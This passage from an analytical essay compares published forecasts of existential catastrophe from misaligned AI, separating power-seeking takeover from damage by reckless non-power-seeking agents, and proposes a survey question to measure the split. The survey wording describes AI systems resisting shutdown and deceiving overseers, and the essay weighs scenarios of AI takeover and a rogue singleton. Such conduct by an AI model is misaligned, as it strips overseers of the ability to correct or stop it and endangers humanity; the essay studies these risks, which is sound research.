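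The outcomes also differ. The panel gave only a 40 per cent chance that the permanent disempowerment of humanity by AI would be an existential catastrophe. Some forecasters who doubted this might still have said that it "drastically curtailed" humanity's potential. Dividing the 1 per cent by 0.4 to remove that step gives 2.5 per cent, which is again more than the 2.4 per cent it is supposed to be part of. These corrections are rough because they mix medians from separate questions, but either the horizon or the definition could account for the whole gap without any catastrophes from reckless agents.

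Samotsvety's forecasts of 38 and 25 per cent would give 13 / 38, or 34 per cent, but the difference between them includes misuse.

Subtraction works only if the narrower event has the lower probability, so it fails for AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys. The median in both was 5 per cent for catastrophe from any AI advances and 10 per cent for catastrophe from inability to control AI, which would give impossible values of −5 per cent for N and −100 per cent for s.

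Consistent answers wouldn't help much either, because the medians tend to be round numbers like 5% or 10%, and an N of half a percentage point would almost never show up in them.

### Aird's database

One place to look for an estimate of N is the database of existential risk estimates that Aird (2020) compiled for the research group Convergence Analysis, partly from a literature review by three other researchers. In the post introducing it, *Database of existential risk estimates*, he explains that people worried about these risks had relied heavily on one informal 2008 survey, and he hoped that a wider range of figures would make any single one less influential.

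None of the AI entries in the May 2020 version gives a separate figure for accidents. They include Ord's estimate of 10 per cent for "unaligned AI" and the 0.05 per cent that James Fodor gave for the same risk in a reply to Ord. Paul Christiano's entry is his estimate that failure to align AI makes the future about 10 per cent less valuable in expectation, which is not a probability of catastrophe.

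The 2008 survey separated accidents from other causes only for nanotechnology. The median estimates were a 5 per cent chance that molecular nanotech weapons would cause human extinction by 2100, and 0.5 per cent for "the single biggest nanotech accident". The accident share of those two risks is 0.5 / 5.5, or 9 per cent, which matches the figure calculated from Carlsmith's 5 per cent only by coincidence. For AI the survey had a single entry, 5 per cent for extinction caused by superintelligent AI. Splitting that entry in the same way would not have given s, because the nanotechnology split separates accidents from weapons, which correspond to misuse.

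The entry closest to P is based on comments by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher. Aird records about 5 per cent for existential catastrophe through "adversarial optimization against humans only", but warns that this is his own interpretation and that Shah may not have meant the comments literally. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, a wiki page that draws on the database, lists a 2020 estimate of 5 per cent from Shah for "AI-induced existential risk". Subtracting one from the other gives an N of zero, but the two figures are probably the same judgement under different labels.

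An estimate's label can also fail to show that it excludes catastrophes without power-seeking. In its table, AI Impacts describes Carlsmith's and Soares's figures as catastrophe from "advanced, planning, strategic AI", with no mention of power-seeking. A reader who saw only the table would assume that the figures included catastrophes without it.

The same table has other pairs of estimates, each from one person, but subtracting them is no easier to justify. Buck Shlegeris gave 50 per cent in 2020 for existential risk from AI and 25 per cent in 2023 for an "AI coup". These figures would imply a share of 50 per cent if his views had not changed in between and the first figure included no misuse. Katja Grace gave 7 per cent in 2022 for AI destroying the world and 19 per cent in 2023 for a bad future because AI agents with bad goals control cognitive labour, a difference of −12 points.

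Aird, who last updated the database in May 2023, cautions that it is often hard to tell exactly what someone is estimating, and that the estimates are probably not very independent because many forecasters had seen one another's numbers. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, where the literature review began, advises against combining estimates without carefully reviewing how they might interact.

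### Two individual breakdowns

The wiki page includes one useful list, in which Peter Wildeford, who works on AI safety, divides the possible futures up to 2100 into thirteen scenarios. Two involve misaligned AI. He gives a 13 per cent chance that "an unaligned rogue AI system creates a singleton", meaning a single power that controls the world, and a 1 per cent chance that such a system causes complete human extinction.

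Creating a singleton is power-seeking almost by definition, but a system could cause extinction without seeking power. The whole 1 per cent for extinction could therefore be N, which would make s 1 / (13 + 1), or about 7 per cent. However, the word "rogue" suggests that Wildeford may well have meant a system that fights humanity and wins, in which case s is zero. The list also has no entry for a careless system that permanently wrecks civilisation but leaves survivors, though the 0.05 per cent for unknown causes might include it. AI Impacts notes that he has since changed his estimate of the total risk.

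Christiano's 2023 breakdown allows a higher share. He put the probability of AI takeover at 22 per cent, of most humans dying for other reasons at 9 per cent, and of humanity irreversibly damaging its future in some other way at 15 per cent. If every takeover belongs to P, the whole 9 per cent belongs to N, and the 15 per cent lies outside misalignment, s is 9 / 31, or 29 per cent. Counting the 15 per cent as N too gives 24 / 46, or 52 per cent. Both figures could be far too high, because the 9 per cent may be mostly war and terrorism. They could also be too low if some of his takeovers are voluntary handovers of control.

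### What researchers say about the share

There seems to be no published figure for s. In *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, David Krueger objects that "accident" makes an obvious risk sound unpredictable. The nearest thing to a direct statement about s comes from the discussion of that piece, where Seb Farquhar took Krueger to believe that negligent but unintended events might make up "maybe even the majority of the probability" of existential catastrophe.

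Krueger was writing about negligence by the people who build and deploy AI, which does not imply an accident share above 50 per cent. If a company carelessly releases a system that then seizes power, the catastrophe belongs to P even though it was negligent and unintended. Farquhar's reading is therefore compatible with any value of s, including zero.

In the same discussion, Rob Bensinger used "accident" for anything sufficiently bad that AI does without its developers intending it. He would include the case of a would-be dictator whose AI turns out to be misaligned. By that definition, practically all of M is accidental, and the accident share is close to 100 per cent even if reckless agents pose no danger.

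By contrast, the LessWrong post *What failure looks like is not an existential risk* argues that broken technology could hardly cause extinction by itself, because billions of people have little to do with AI and fallback systems could keep farming and transport going. It adds that AI systems heading off in "random, uncoordinated directions" would not be enough either. These arguments are a reason to put N near zero if only extinction counts.

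The argument applies best to systems that stop doing something people need. It applies less well to the agent in version two of the chemical-plant case, because the gas it releases also kills people who have never used AI. But chemical plants are spread unevenly around the world, so remote communities would probably survive even thousands of leaks. The case for a larger N therefore depends more on permanent collapse than on extinction.

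### The ranges side by side

The table shows what each source allows when its own figures are the only constraint (s in per cent):

| Source | Treatment of N | Implied range for s |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 5% | Excluded | Undefined; any value from 0 to 95 is possible |
| Superforecasters on his premises, 1% | Excluded | Undefined; 0 to 99 |
| Soares, 77% | Excluded | Undefined; 0 to 23 |
| Ord, 10% | Merged with P | 0 to 100 |
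| Bensinger's survey, 30% | Merged with P | 0 to 100 |
| AI Impacts' surveys, 5 to 10% | Merged with P, misuse and war | 0 to 100 |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Counted if enough people die | 0 to 100 |
| Clarke and colleagues, part 1 counted as P | In the residual category | 0 to 29 on medians, 0 to 36 on means |
| Clarke and colleagues, part 1 counted as N | In the residual category and part 1 | 0 to 46 on medians, 0 to 59 on means |
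| Christiano, if no takeover belongs to N | Inside broader categories | 0 to 52 |
| Wildeford, if his list leaves nothing out | Perhaps inside one scenario | 0 to 7 |
| AI developers' ratings | Mostly unseparated, in words | None |

The ranges can't be averaged. Soares's upper limit is low because he thinks a takeover is very likely, while Wildeford's is low because he puts the chance of extinction by rogue AI at only 1 per cent.

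### A question that would measure the share

A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* suggested that forecasters who publish a narrow estimate should also discuss the more general risk, so that readers don't get a false sense of security. The commenter added that relative levels of risk are easier to compare between people than absolute ones, because some people are simply more optimistic than others. Both points favour asking for the share directly. A survey could put it like this:

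> Out of 1,000 imagined existential catastrophes caused by misaligned AI before 2100, how many would belong to each of the two groups below? "Misaligned" means that the AI systems responsible had objectives their designers did not intend, and "existential" means that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. Catastrophes that people caused on purpose, or that happened only because an AI system lacked skill or information, are excluded. In group A, at least one of the AI systems responsible was actively trying to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend, for example by resisting shutdown or deceiving its overseers. In group B, none of them was trying to do this, and they did the damage with power that people had given them. The two answers should add up to 1,000 and can include decimals.

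A respondent's accident share is their answer to B divided by 1,000. Mixed cases count toward A, and a gradual handover of control to systems that never sought it counts toward B.

The organisers should also ask for the probability of the opening event, M. They could then give each person's share a weight in proportion to the risk that person sees:

pooled s = (M₁s₁ + M₂s₂ + …) / (M₁ + M₂ + …).

Before they answer, respondents should sort the three versions of the chemical-plant case, scaled up to the whole world. Version one belongs in neither group, version two belongs in B, and version three belongs in A. Anyone who sorts them differently would be answering a different question, so the organisers could report those answers separately.

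The scale of 1,000 is for people who think N is tiny. A forecaster with P at 1 per cent and N at 1 in 100,000 would write 1 under B. Response formats can greatly change estimates of small risks, so half of the sample should answer in odds instead. The form should also let people leave the question blank, because a forced guess from someone who has never thought about reckless agents would look the same in the results as a considered estimate.
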